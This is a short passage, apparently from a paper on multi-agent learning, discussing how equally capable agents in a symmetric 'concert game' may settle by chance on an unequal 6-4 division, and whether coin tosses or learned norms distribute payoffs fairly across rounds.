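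If the inequality remains, it may be due to the agents' positions or to chance. Equal learners can settle on 6 and 4 in one run and 4 and 6 in the next, with neither position doing better on average across runs. A coin toss can be a fair way to choose between two such divisions. Stastny and colleagues call a coin toss the most reasonable solution in the symmetric version of the concert game, and if the agents toss again in every round, their payoffs even out. With a learned norm, chance settles the division early in training, and the agent that loses may get the smaller share in every round afterwards.
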